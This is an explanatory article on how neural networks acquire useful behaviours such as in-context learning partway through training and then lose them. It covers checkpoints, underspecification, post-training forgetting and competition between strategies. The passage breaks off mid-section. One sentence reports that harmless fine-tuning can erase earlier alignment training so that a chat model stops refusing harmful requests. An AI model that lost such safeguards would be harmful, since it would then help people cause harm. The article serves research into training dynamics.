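# Desirable behaviours that appear during training and then fade away

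## How a model can gain a behaviour and then lose it

A neural network can acquire a useful behaviour partway through training and lose it before training ends. The metric developers use to monitor training may keep improving the whole time. Researchers have found such cases in small networks trained on artificial data and in language models with billions of weights, though the two kinds of evidence do not always agree. Developers therefore can't assume that a finished model will still have a good behaviour they saw partway through training.

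### Training, checkpoints and stages

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a very large set of numbers, its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. At each step a program runs the network on a batch of examples, sums up its errors in a single number, the loss, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers that number. In its simplest form the rule is

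θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

where θₜ stands for all the weights at step t, L for the loss on the batch, ∇L for the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 0.11 for 0.9 and 0.01 for 0.99. It has no term for preserving valuable behaviours. The model uses the same weights for every example, so a training step that improves its answer to one question can change its answer to another.

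Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Anyone who has a checkpoint can load it and test it like a finished model. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) used checkpoints to study what a model learns and forgets at different points in training, and said that very few developers of large language models release the intermediate ones.

The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the checkpoints of every stage of their language model, and the order of those stages is typical:

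- **Pretraining** runs over up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text.
- **Midtraining** continues on 100 billion tokens of selected text, rich in mathematics, code and question answering. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens then extend the length of document the model can handle.
- **Post-training** begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The model first learns from sample answers and then from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes last. Here the model produces its own answers, and training makes those that earn a reward more likely.

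The stages differ greatly in length. The larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 47 days to train through the end of the long-document stage, including a day and a half of midtraining. Post-training took about nine days. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* tests Olmo 3 at points during training, and its 2026 list of checkpoints runs to step 1,413,814 in pretraining but only to step 47,600 in midtraining. Although the later stages are short, they are where the data and the objective change.

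Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, followed the same order and released six checkpoints, one for each major stage. An outsider can use these checkpoints to see that a behaviour vanished between two stages, but not whether it came and went within a single stage.

### Several strategies, one score

Suppose a hotel trains a small model to answer guests' questions. Each training example contains the day's notice sheet, a question and the correct answer. Some examples ask when breakfast starts. Breakfast was at 7 in all of them, and the sheet always listed that time. The model can answer correctly by copying the time from the sheet, or by giving a 7 stored in its weights regardless of the sheet. Each is a strategy, an internal way of solving the training task. Training data are ambiguous when several strategies all give the right answer on them.

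The loss does not show which strategy the model uses, because it depends only on the probability of the correct answer. A model that gives "7" a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 with either strategy. Testing the model on old examples held back from training does not help, because the sheet and the stored time agree there too. To tell the strategies apart, the hotel has to put a different time on some of the sheets, say a hundred, and ask the question again. A model that copies will match the altered sheets 100% of the time, and a model that relies on the stored time will match them 0% of the time. A score in between suggests a mixture of the two.

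A test on inputs unlike the training data is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. It can show which strategy the model is using only if the two strategies give different answers on those inputs. Sheets in a new typeface, for example, would be unlike the training data, but both strategies would still yield 7, so the hotel couldn't tell which one the model was using.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with about equally good scores on held-out data. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, they trained models that differed only in some arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets a run's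 starting point. The models scored alike on held-out data but diverged on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. A changed environment that made all models worse by the same amount would not produce that spread. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that the training objective is by definition an estimate from in-domain data, so it does not determine performance on any other distribution.

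In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to turn synthetic statements into questions. The training sentences fitted both a rule based on word order and a rule based on grammatical structure, and every model reached 100% accuracy on sentences of the same kind. On sentences where the rules disagree, every run whose accuracy stabilised ended at either 100% or 0%.

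Real data are often less ambiguous than this. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tasks built from real changes of setting, found that scores were nearly as consistent across repeated runs out of distribution (OOD) as in distribution. They varied by an average of 2.6 percentage points OOD and 2.0 in distribution, leaving out two datasets on which the OOD measure was noisier by construction. *WILDS* suggests that the scores may be this consistent because the benchmark supplies training data from several settings and a separate OOD set for choosing among models. If the hotel had changed its breakfast hours now and then, the stored 7 would have been wrong for some training examples, and the loss would have favoured copying.

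The hotel wants the copying strategy because it expects its hours to change. Another hotel, where the night staff often mistype the sheet, might prefer the stored time. The people who develop or use a model always judge which behaviour is desirable, and the loss may not reflect their judgement. The unwanted strategy can even have the lower loss. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks did help predict the diagnosis, so a model would have to use them to get the best possible score on those pictures, but a patient who has not seen a doctor has no marks.

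Much smaller differences in loss can also matter. After a model answers every training question correctly, its loss can still fall, for instance from 0.01 to 0.001 as the probability it gives the right answer rises from 0.99 to 0.999. If a second strategy provides this extra confidence, training can shift the model towards that strategy while accuracy on the training task stays at 100%.

### Four patterns over time

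A developer who runs the same OOD test on a series of checkpoints can plot the scores as a curve. The curves in the literature fall into four patterns. The table gives invented percentage scores for the hotel's altered-sheet test.

| Pattern | Training data | Checkpoint 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Same throughout | 5 | 60 | 95 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Transient | Same throughout | 5 | 60 | 95 | 70 | 30 | 5 |
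| Overwritten | New after checkpoint 3 | 5 | 60 | 95 | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Oscillating | Same throughout | 5 | 60 | 95 | 8 | 93 | 11 |

Many skills are persistent, meaning that a model keeps them once it has them. Sun and Dredze tested pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a small open language model. Its scores rose early and then held steady on one group of tasks, and never improved during pretraining on the rest. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed a model of program code over two trillion tokens. Where Python's grammar dictates what comes next, the loss reached its floor within the first 4% of training. Over the remaining 96%, it stayed flat in 20 of 24 measured series and rose in four, although 14 counted as rising under the strictest threshold.

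That network's internals were much less stable. Only 14% of the neurons that responded most strongly to a given piece of Python grammar at 84 billion tokens were still among the strongest responders at the end of training. A behaviour can evidently persist while the parts of the network that produce it change, so internal change alone is poor evidence that the behaviour is fading.

A transient behaviour appears and then fades within a single training run, with no change in the training data. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known case, in which small transformers learned to use information in the prompt and later stopped using it while the loss kept falling. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports another, in which a small model learned to complete analogies and then gradually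 gave the correct answer a lower probability as training continued. Both cases come from small models on artificial tasks, and neither shows how often this happens in large language models.

Overwriting is the loss of a behaviour after a later training stage with different data or a different objective. The developer at least knows when the risk begins. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found that harmless further fine-tuning could erase behaviour from earlier alignment training while leaving the model's capabilities intact. A chat model can similarly stop refusing harmful requests.

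How much a model loses during fine-tuning depends heavily on the type of task it is trained on. When Sun and Dredze fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on tasks of choosing a label, performance on tasks of writing text fell by 61.4% on average. Fine-tuning on writing tasks changed performance on the labelling tasks by a statistically insignificant 0.3%. The researchers explain that writing includes the skills needed for labelling, but labelling does not include all those needed for writing. They add that the model did no better than chance on the labelling tasks before fine-tuning, so it had little performance to lose.

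Common benchmarks can miss the damage. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal texts. Its scores for factual knowledge and for following instructions changed by less than 1%, while its robustness across languages dropped by 16.4%. The researchers caution that some changes after post-training are trade-offs, good or bad depending on the application. For example, a legal firm that works only in English might accept the drop in robustness across languages.

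Later training stages don't always do serious harm. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, question by question. They counted a question as forgotten if a model answered it correctly before a stage and wrongly after it. After correcting for lucky guesses, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting in widely used training pipelines. They also point out that a model may still have the knowledge in its weights when it starts getting a question wrong. The old prompt may just no longer bring that knowledge out, in which case the loss could be easy to repair.

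An oscillating behaviour disappears and comes back repeatedly across the checkpoints of one run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 3 checkpoints a list of solved sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose true answer broke the sequence. The 32-billion-weight model got 81% of these final sums right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The training text came in random order from one mixture throughout, and both the loss and ordinary benchmarks looked stable. An observer could have mistaken the behaviour for a persistent one after testing only the first and last of these checkpoints, or for a transient one after testing only the first two.

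The four rows of the table are identical up to the third checkpoint. Someone who measures a good property at that point cannot tell from the 95% score, or from the rise before it, whether the finished model will still have the property. The score may also be a poor guide to nearby checkpoints. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares language models that were first trained on an artificial formal language with models that were not. In one pair, the model that started on the formal language scored 2.93 points higher on a grammar test at step 10,000. Across six checkpoints from the second half of the same run, it scored 0.28 points lower on average and was ahead at only two of the six.

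## Ask whether another strategy can replace the behaviour: the case of in-context learning

A network may drop a behaviour when training finds another way to reach the same or a lower loss. Researchers have studied this most closely with in-context learning (ICL), where a model solves a task using information in the prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, if a user pastes in ten customer complaints, each labelled with a department, a language model will assign an eleventh by the same scheme. The alternative is in-weights learning (IWL), where the model solves a task using associations stored in its weights during training. In the hotel example, copying the breakfast time from the sheet is ICL, and giving the stored 7 is IWL.

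### A task that both strategies solve

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, designed a task that a network can solve either way. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence shows eight pictures, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth picture, the query. The network has to predict the query's label.

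Each character keeps the same label in every sequence, so the network can memorise the label. In "bursty" sequences, the query's character also appears three times among the eight pictures, so the network can instead find a match and copy the label next to it. A second character also appears three times, so the network can't succeed by giving the most common label.

Singh and colleagues used this task but made every training sequence bursty and trained for much longer. Their standard network was a transformer with 12 layers and a width of 64, which means it represents each item in the sequence by 64 numbers. They trained it on 1,600 characters for up to 50 million steps. The drawings allow more than 10²⁷ different sequences, so sequences would hardly ever have repeated during training.

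To find out which strategy the network was using, the researchers ran two tests from the earlier study:

- **The ICL test** shows four drawings each of two characters. One character gets the label 0 and the other gets 1, at random for each sequence, so labels stored during training are useless. The score compares only the probabilities of 0 and 1, and guessing gives 50%.
- **The IWL test** keeps the labels from training but leaves the query's character out of the eight pictures. The network has no match to copy from and has to know the label. With 1,600 possible labels, guessing gives 0.06%.

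The network reached 100% accuracy on the training sequences. Its score on the in-context learning test rose and then fell until the ability had disappeared, while its score on the in-weights learning test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Both seeds showed the same pattern.

The IWL score probably climbed so slowly because the test was unlike the training data, where the right label always appears somewhere in the prompt. When Singh and colleagues put the right label into the test prompt next to a wrong character, networks scored better and began to improve sooner. Those networks were apparently combining stored knowledge with the list of labels in the prompt, so the two strategies are less separate than the two tests make them appear.

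### How a short run hid the fade

Chan and colleagues had stopped training at 500,000 steps, 1% of the length of the later run. In the setting that Singh and colleagues copied, the ICL score had not yet peaked by then, so the earlier experiment showed no fade. When some of the training sequences were not bursty, however, certain networks did lose an early tendency towards ICL. That fade is easier to explain, because a network can't copy a label that is missing from the prompt and has to memorise it to get those sequences right. In the longer run, memorising replaced copying even though copying would have solved every training example.

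A steady curve is therefore evidence only about the training steps it covers. A developer who sees a behaviour hold for the first 10 billion tokens of a planned trillion has seen only 1% of the run.

A stricter test can detect the decline of ICL earlier. Singh and colleagues tried prompts that swap two labels from training. If character X always had the label 23 and character Y had 24, the prompt pairs X with 24 and Y with 23. When the query is X, a network that answers 24 is using the prompt, and one that answers 23 is using its weights. In a fairly short run with 12,800 characters, the ordinary ICL test showed no decline, but the score on swapped labels had already risen above 50% and started to fall. A likely reason is that the ordinary test accepts only 0 or 1 as an answer, so the label stored in the weights is never an option. With 1,600 characters, the networks followed the swapped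 labels less than half the time at every point in training.

### What speeds up or delays the fade

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with different networks and data. Weight decay (a training penalty that pulls weights towards zero), network width and most of the changes below affected the fade.

| Change to the experiment | Peak of the ICL score | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
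| More layers | No clear trend; lower with 18 layers than with 12 | About equally steep |
| More characters | Higher | Gentler |
| More drawings of each character (10, 15, 20) | Higher | Steeper |
| Moderately uneven frequencies (exponent 1) | Much later | Gentler |
| Very uneven frequencies (exponent 2) | None, as ICL never appeared | None |
| Language-model tokens in place of pictures | Lower and earlier | Sooner |

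More data helped most when it added new characters. The researchers compared two datasets of 256,000 picture-label pairs, one with 12,800 characters and 20 pictures of each, the other with 1,600 characters and 160 pictures of each. ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly on the first dataset. The researchers suggest this may be because each character appears less often, which would slow memorisation.

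The exponents in the table describe how unevenly the characters appear. The probability of the character at rank x is proportional to

x^(−α)

where α is the exponent. At α = 0, all characters are equally common. Over 1,600 characters, the commonest one accounts for 13% of appearances at α = 1 and for 61% at α = 2. In the second case the five commonest together account for 89%, so a network can get most answers right by memorising very few labels, and it has little need for ICL.

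Word frequencies in many natural languages follow a distribution with an exponent α close to 1. Chan and colleagues found that networks trained at that exponent, measured between 400,000 and 500,000 steps, could both use the prompt to label new characters and recall the labels of common ones. Singh and colleagues trained for longer and concluded that moderate unevenness delays the fade but does not prevent it, and that the only effective way to keep both abilities was to stop training at the right time.

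To get closer to language, they replaced the pictures with token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a language model. They took these from four sizes of LLaMA, a family of language models, and sorted similar tokens into 3,200 classes of five. Two groupings per model gave eight datasets. ICL was transient on all eight, although with one random starting point it never appeared. The network still had to match items to labels, so this result is only weak evidence about networks that learn to predict ordinary text.

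### The same replacement in other tasks

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found a similar fade in a task without labels. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random between a fixed number of states, here ten, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each training sequence came from one chain in a set of between 4 and 2,048. The researchers tested the network on these chains and on new ones.

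One good strategy is to count. If state i has already occurred nᵢ times in the sequence, and state j came next on nᵢⱼ of those occasions, the estimated probability that j comes next is

(1 + nᵢⱼ) / (k + nᵢ)

where k is the number of states. After 20 visits to a state, 8 of which led to state j, the estimate is 9/30, or 0.30. Counting works equally well on any chain, including one that the network has never met.

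The other strategy is to memorise the training chains. The network calculates how probable each stored chain makes the sequence so far, then averages the chains' predictions, giving the most weight to the best match. Once it has identified the right chain, it has the exact probabilities, whereas the counts are still rough estimates. Memorising therefore gives a lower loss on the training data. On a new chain, memorising gives the wrong probabilities because the network averages the predictions of stored chains that only look similar.

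With 128 training chains, the network's error dropped on both the training chains and new ones after about 600 steps, then rose only on the new ones. The network mostly relied on memorised chains when there were few training chains and on counting when there were many. With an intermediate number, it started with memorised chains, switched to counting, and slowly went back to memorised chains.

Park and colleagues tracked the change using only training chains. They wrote down four candidate strategies, including the two above, and found the weighted mixture that best matched the network's predictions at each checkpoint. The mixture weights shifted from counting to memorising while the error on training chains changed smoothly. The same weights predicted how the error on new chains would rise. This method requires knowing the candidate strategies exactly, which researchers rarely do for a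 language model.

Other small systems provide similar evidence. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the fade in several tasks, including one that a one-layer transformer solves without forming induction heads. Attention heads carry information between positions in a transformer's prompt, and an induction head is one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) tries to explain the fade by examining the circuits of smaller networks.

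This effect may not require transformers. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied kernel machines, a simpler type of learner whose internal features stay fixed. Each prompt contained examples of a linear rule, and the learner had to apply the rule to a new input. In one case, the training data used only 16 rules. The best possible solution for that data treats every prompt as an instance of one of the 16, so a learner that optimised its objective perfectly would fail on new rules. Their theory predicts that as the number of training examples grows, the error on new rules falls and then rises, while the error on the 16 training rules keeps falling. These predictions closely matched experiments with up to 50,000 training examples.

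### What happens in models trained on real text

Singh and colleagues name the lack of experiments on large language models as perhaps their most significant limitation. They suggest that natural text might delay the fade because it contains a very large number of different words with uneven frequencies, and both properties slowed the decline in the Omniglot experiments. They thought this might explain why nobody had yet documented the fade in large language models, but warned that it could still appear as developers train small models on more and more data.

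Text may also protect ICL because many words change their meaning from one document to another, so a single stored association would often be wrong. The rival strategy then has a higher loss than ICL on part of the training data. Chan and colleagues created a similar situation by giving each character several possible labels and keeping that character's label fixed only within a sequence. The more labels each character had, the more the networks used the prompt.

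Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, found an ability that fades in models trained on real text. They studied checkpoints of the MultiBERTs, language models that learned from books and Wikipedia by filling in missing words. Using sentences such as "The dog is happy", they tested whether the model's internal representations distinguished the noun from the adjective. They then replaced both words with random vectors that the model had not encountered in training. A model can still tell the two apart by their positions, as a reader can in "the gluck is wug".

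A simple classifier that read the representations could do this early in training, but its accuracy had dropped to chance by the end. The researchers also swapped real words, as in "The happy is dog". Over training, the representations came to reflect each word's usual role more than its position in the sentence. These results are averages over three seeds and concern information inside the model, which is not quite the same as the model's behaviour.

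Anand and colleagues therefore also tested the answers of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with 1.4 billion weights. They gave the model the premises that all X are Y and all Y are Z, and it had to complete "Therefore, all X are". Over training, accuracy rose to nearly 100% when ordinary letters filled the three places, but when an unseen token replaced X, accuracy spiked early and then fell below chance.

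This is narrower than a general loss of ICL. In their experiments with small networks, training moved the vectors for known words far away from the random values they started with. A random vector is thus a much stranger input late in training than early on, which could explain part of the drop. Most of these small networks could still use the prompt when the words were familiar. The loss can matter in practice all the same, because real vocabularies include tokens that hardly occur in the training text, and models respond to some of them bizarrely. (Resetting the word vectors at intervals preserved the ability in small networks.)

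Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, found no general fade of in-context learning when they tested the whole Pythia family throughout pretraining. In one of their tasks, a string of random tokens is repeated and the model must predict the next token, which it cannot recall from stored text. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, could barely do this at step 512 but was starting to succeed by step 1,000. At the end of training, every model with at least 410 million weights scored between 93% and 100% in the settings they report. Accuracy was lower for rare tokens, but the gap narrowed until about step 20,000 and then stayed roughly constant.

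Both studies include Pythia-1.4B. Their results are compatible if the model kept its ability to use the prompt for tokens it had learned, even rare ones, but lost it for tokens it had never trained on. The tasks also differ, so this is only a plausible reading. Niu and colleagues also found that performance at translating a word from a few example pairs improved steadily during pretraining. Performance fluctuated on a harder task, in which the prompt swaps the capitals of two countries and the model has to answer from the prompt instead of from the facts it learned in training.

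The parts of a model that carry out ICL can change while the ability stays, as with the Python grammar in Wilam's code model. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output compactly represents the task shown by the examples in the prompt. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, but the researchers never saw a function-vector head become an induction head.

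Accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt kept rising throughout. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads that were not also strong function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Function-vector heads had taken over from induction heads, but they also used the prompt, so in-context learning survived.

An overall ICL score can also hide losses. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured task recognition and task learning separately in six families of language models. They measured task recognition by giving the examples in the prompt random labels, so a model could only identify the kind of task and rely on stored knowledge. They measured task learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols, so a model had to learn from the prompt what the symbols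 meant. The task-learning test is closer to the Omniglot ICL test.

The two abilities often moved in opposite directions from one checkpoint to the next. With correct labels, ICL was best at the end of training, but the two abilities usually peaked at different times. Scores also fluctuated during training. A developer who cares about task learning could miss a decline in it by looking only at the score with correct labels. The two abilities generally conflicted less in larger Pythia models, and Wang and colleagues suggest that more weights leave room for both.

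Memorising also seems to happen at a different time when models train on real text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) examines passages that Pythia models can reproduce word for word. The models did much of this memorising before step 20,000, while they were learning basic language skills or even earlier. In the small tasks, memorised answers took over late in training. The finding is a reason not to expect a language model to generalise first and memorise afterwards, although reciting a passage is not the same as having a stored answer to every question a prompt might contain.

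These studies suggest that models are unlikely to lose ICL entirely during ordinary pretraining of the lengths covered. Those lengths are modest by current standards. Two of Wang and colleagues' models trained on over a trillion tokens, while Olmo 3's pretraining used 5.9 trillion.

### Name the rivals before trusting the behaviour

A developer who sees a good behaviour at one checkpoint should write down the other strategies that would reach the same loss on the training data, and check how often each would give a wrong answer on that data. Suppose the hotel has 10,000 training examples about breakfast. If the sheet gives a time other than 7 in 2,000 of them, a network that always answers 7 gets a fifth of the examples wrong, and the loss strongly favours copying the time from the sheet. If the sheet gives another time in only five examples, the network could store the 7 and the five exceptions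 instead of copying.

For a rival strategy to replace in-context learning, the network must also be able to store what that strategy needs. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a study of classification from examples in the prompt, normally trains on some 410 million labelling rules, far too many for the model to memorise, so it tests for transience in a separate set-up. The hotel could similarly protect against memorisation by printing a random breakfast time on each training sheet and changing the correct answer to match.

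Once the developer has identified a rival strategy, the test should use cases where that strategy and the wanted behaviour give different answers, as the altered breakfast sheets do. A sheet that announces a wine tasting at 8 would not work, because the network has no stored time for the tasting. The network might copy that time correctly long after it has stopped using the sheet for breakfast times.

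## Work out why the replacement happens and when

A list of rival strategies shows what could replace a good behaviour, but not whether the replacement will happen during training or how long it will take. It also doesn't explain why in-context learning (ICL) appears first and fades later, if a rival ends up with lower loss and training could go straight to it. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but nearly all the evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

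### How a small network changes strategy

The most detailed explanation is in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, a 2025 follow-up by most of the team that documented the fade on Omniglot. The researchers simplified the task to trace what each part of the network does. Each training sequence contains two labelled pictures and a query that shows the same character as one of them. The network has two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers, the blocks in an ordinary transformer that process each position separately.

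After long training on 12,800 characters, the network had lost ICL. It recalled which label went with the query, but could give that label only by copying it from the prompt. The researchers call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). When the right label was in the prompt but next to the wrong picture, the network scored 98.7%, where guessing gives 50%. When the right label was missing from the prompt, the network gave it only 0.08% of the time, even after a much longer run. A hotel model with this strategy would answer 7 if a 7 appeared anywhere on the sheet, even as the closing time of the pool.

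To see which strategy produced the answers, the researchers used the swapped-label test from the 2023 study, which they call the Flip evaluator. In this test, ICL gives the label that the prompt pairs with the query's character, and CIWL gives the one from training. Both labels are in the prompt, so either strategy can produce its answer. The score is the share of answers that follow the prompt, from 1 for pure ICL to 0 for pure CIWL. It peaked early, then fell past 0.5 and ended at 0. The network had both abilities between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, so CIWL could replace ICL as the source of the answers while the network was still able to do ICL.

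The two strategies use the same layers differently. For ICL, heads in layer 1 attend from each label to the picture before it and copy information about that picture to the label's position. Heads in layer 2 then attend from the query to the label whose picture matches, and copy that label into the answer. These are the induction heads described earlier. For CIWL, the heads in layer 1 attend from each label to itself rather than to the picture before it. Layer 2 still finds a label that matches the query and copies it, but the match comes from an association the network learned during training. The researchers think layer 1 turns each label into something like a typical picture of its character, though they could not check this directly.

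They tested each layer's role by combining layers from different checkpoints of one run. They first put layer 2 from the end of training, when the network used CIWL, into every earlier checkpoint. Except at the very start of training, the combined networks behaved almost exactly like the originals, so ICL still rose and fell at the same times. When they instead combined layer 1 from a single checkpoint with layer 2 from later ones, the behaviour stayed as it had been at the layer 1 checkpoint. Layer 2's function therefore stays the same throughout the change of strategy, while layer 1's function changes.

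### Why the temporary strategy appears at all

Sharing layer 2 helps ICL to form. The researchers trained the same kind of network on data that only ICL could solve, with new labels for the characters in every sequence. The network got stuck at a high loss, but learned quickly once they gave it the finished layer 2 from the ordinary run. That layer might have kept traces of the ICL it had earlier supported, so they repeated the experiment with layer 2 from a network that had only seen data solvable by CIWL. This layer also enabled ICL, but only if they took it between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into the run.

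The researchers conclude that a temporary strategy has to be useful, lie on the path to the final strategy, and form quickly. ICL lowers the loss on the training data, can use a layer that training towards CIWL builds, and forms before CIWL is complete. When the researchers moved a CIWL-only network to the ordinary data early in its training, ICL appeared and then faded, but when they moved it late, ICL never appeared.

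The researchers also ruled out two simpler explanations. ICL is not a necessary step towards CIWL, because CIWL developed on much the same schedule when they prevented layer 1 from attending to the previous item. ICL also did not arise just from lucky starting weights. When they disabled the three heads in layer 1 that had contributed most to ICL and trained again from the same starting weights, ICL still appeared, slightly later.

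### A formula that reproduces the fade

The researchers condensed their explanation into a small mathematical model with the loss

L = (L_ICL + μ) × L_rival + α‖a⊗d‖²

The model adjusts four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, each of which stands for a part of the network. ICL needs a, b and c, and its rival CIWL needs d, b and c. The lists b and c therefore play the role of the shared layer 2, while a and d represent the two competing uses of layer 1. The other symbols are:

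- **L_ICL** measures how far a, b and c together are from the values that would make ICL perfect.
- **L_rival** measures the same for d, b and c.
- **μ** is a disadvantage that ICL keeps even when it is fully learned.
- **α** sets the strength of the competition.
- **‖a⊗d‖²** is the squared size of a multiplied by the squared size of d, so it is large only when both are large.

The first part of the formula is a product, so it falls to zero if either factor does, which means one good strategy is enough. If μ is above zero, however, only the rival can bring the product to zero. The researchers made the rival slower to learn by giving d 160 numbers, compared with 20 for a.

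A version with single numbers shows why a then disappears. It is an illustration, not part of the paper. Suppose the network has already learned the shared parts, and that 1 is the ideal value for both a and d:

L = ((1 − a)² + μ)(1 − d)² + αa²d²

Let μ and α both be 0.1. At a = 1 and d = 0, the network relies entirely on ICL, and the loss is 0.10. Raising d to 0.5 cuts the loss to 0.05. Because of the competition term, which matters when a and d are both above zero, reducing a to 0.91 then lowers the loss further, to about 0.048. The table shows the value of a that gives the lowest loss as d grows.

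| d | Best a | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.048 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.029 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss falls with each row of the table, so gradient descent has a continuous route from ICL to the strategy that replaces it. If μ is 0, the loss is already 0 at a = 1 and d = 0, and ICL does not fade. This version leaves out the difference in speed, so it has to start with ICL in place.

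In simulations of the full model, ICL rose and faded from most random starting points. From the rest, the model stayed stuck at a high loss. The simulations also showed an effect the researchers had not looked for, in which the rival briefly got slightly worse just as ICL was forming. They then found the same small setback in the real network's loss. This is better evidence for the formula than the fade is, because they had designed the formula to reproduce the fade.

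### Removing the rival's advantage

The formula suggests that ICL should last if it forms first and has no permanent disadvantage. In the Omniglot task, ICL has to match two different drawings of the same character, whereas CIWL matches a drawing to a label that never changes. Singh and colleagues had suspected in 2023 that imperfect matching was the problem, because attention tends to spread over several items instead of settling completely on one.

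The researchers therefore made the matching picture in the prompt identical to the query. Each character still had 20 drawings, so memorising was as hard as before. ICL now persisted in the small network, and the Flip score approached 1. It also persisted in a 12-layer network like the one from 2023, with no sign of a decline. ICL fades so slowly in that network that even the ordinary run had not finished losing it when training stopped, so the result covers only the length of those runs.

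Language models may keep ICL partly because a word that recurs in a text is often exactly the same token, which makes it easy to match.

The small network's behaviour is sensitive to the setup, though. ICL emerged with only one of the three methods the researchers tried for encoding the order of the items. When they added MLP layers and used five drawings of each character, ICL faded and later came back, so they hesitated to say which strategy such networks would end up with.

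### Competition for room and the size of the weights

The 2023 experiments contain further evidence that the strategies compete. Singh and colleagues found that wider networks reached a higher ICL score and lost it more gradually. To test whether width simply improves ICL, they trained some networks on data that only ICL could solve and others on data that only in-weights learning (IWL) could solve. Extra width consistently helped IWL but not ICL, so the more gradual fade probably came from weaker competition.

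Widening one part of a network can have the opposite effect. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports that widening the MLP layers led to more memorising. Larger MLP layers may provide more storage for memorised answers, while greater width throughout the network may also let the two strategies work side by side. Using a bigger model is therefore not a dependable remedy.

The network's design matters too. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reproduces the Omniglot fade and compares an ordinary network with two others of the same effective depth, one that gains layers during training and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. Both favoured ICL more than the ordinary network. The network with repeated layers sometimes had weaker IWL, but the growing network seemed to keep both abilities.

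In Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had the clearest effect. As they increased the penalty, ICL declined more slowly, until it no longer declined during the runs. IWL rose and then faded instead. They concluded that ICL needs smaller weights than IWL. When they raised the penalty above 0.0001, ICL started to fade again and the IWL score stayed at zero, presumably because the penalty was now harming the whole network.

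They then applied weight decay to one type of layer at a time. ICL still faded when only the attention layers had weight decay, but it lasted better when the MLP layers or the part that reads the pictures had it. Earlier research had linked MLP layers to stored facts, so weight decay may have kept ICL going by making memorising harder. However, MLP layers can't be essential to the fade, since ICL also fades in the two-layer network that has none.

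*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) finds that learning in a two-layer network with one attention head per layer is concentrated in only four patterns of weights. Three of them together carry out ICL, and the fourth stores associations for IWL.

### Choosing the strategy with the smaller error

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain the fade without shared circuits. (Their lead author is not the Chan of the 2022 Omniglot study.) Their simplified model combines two predictors:

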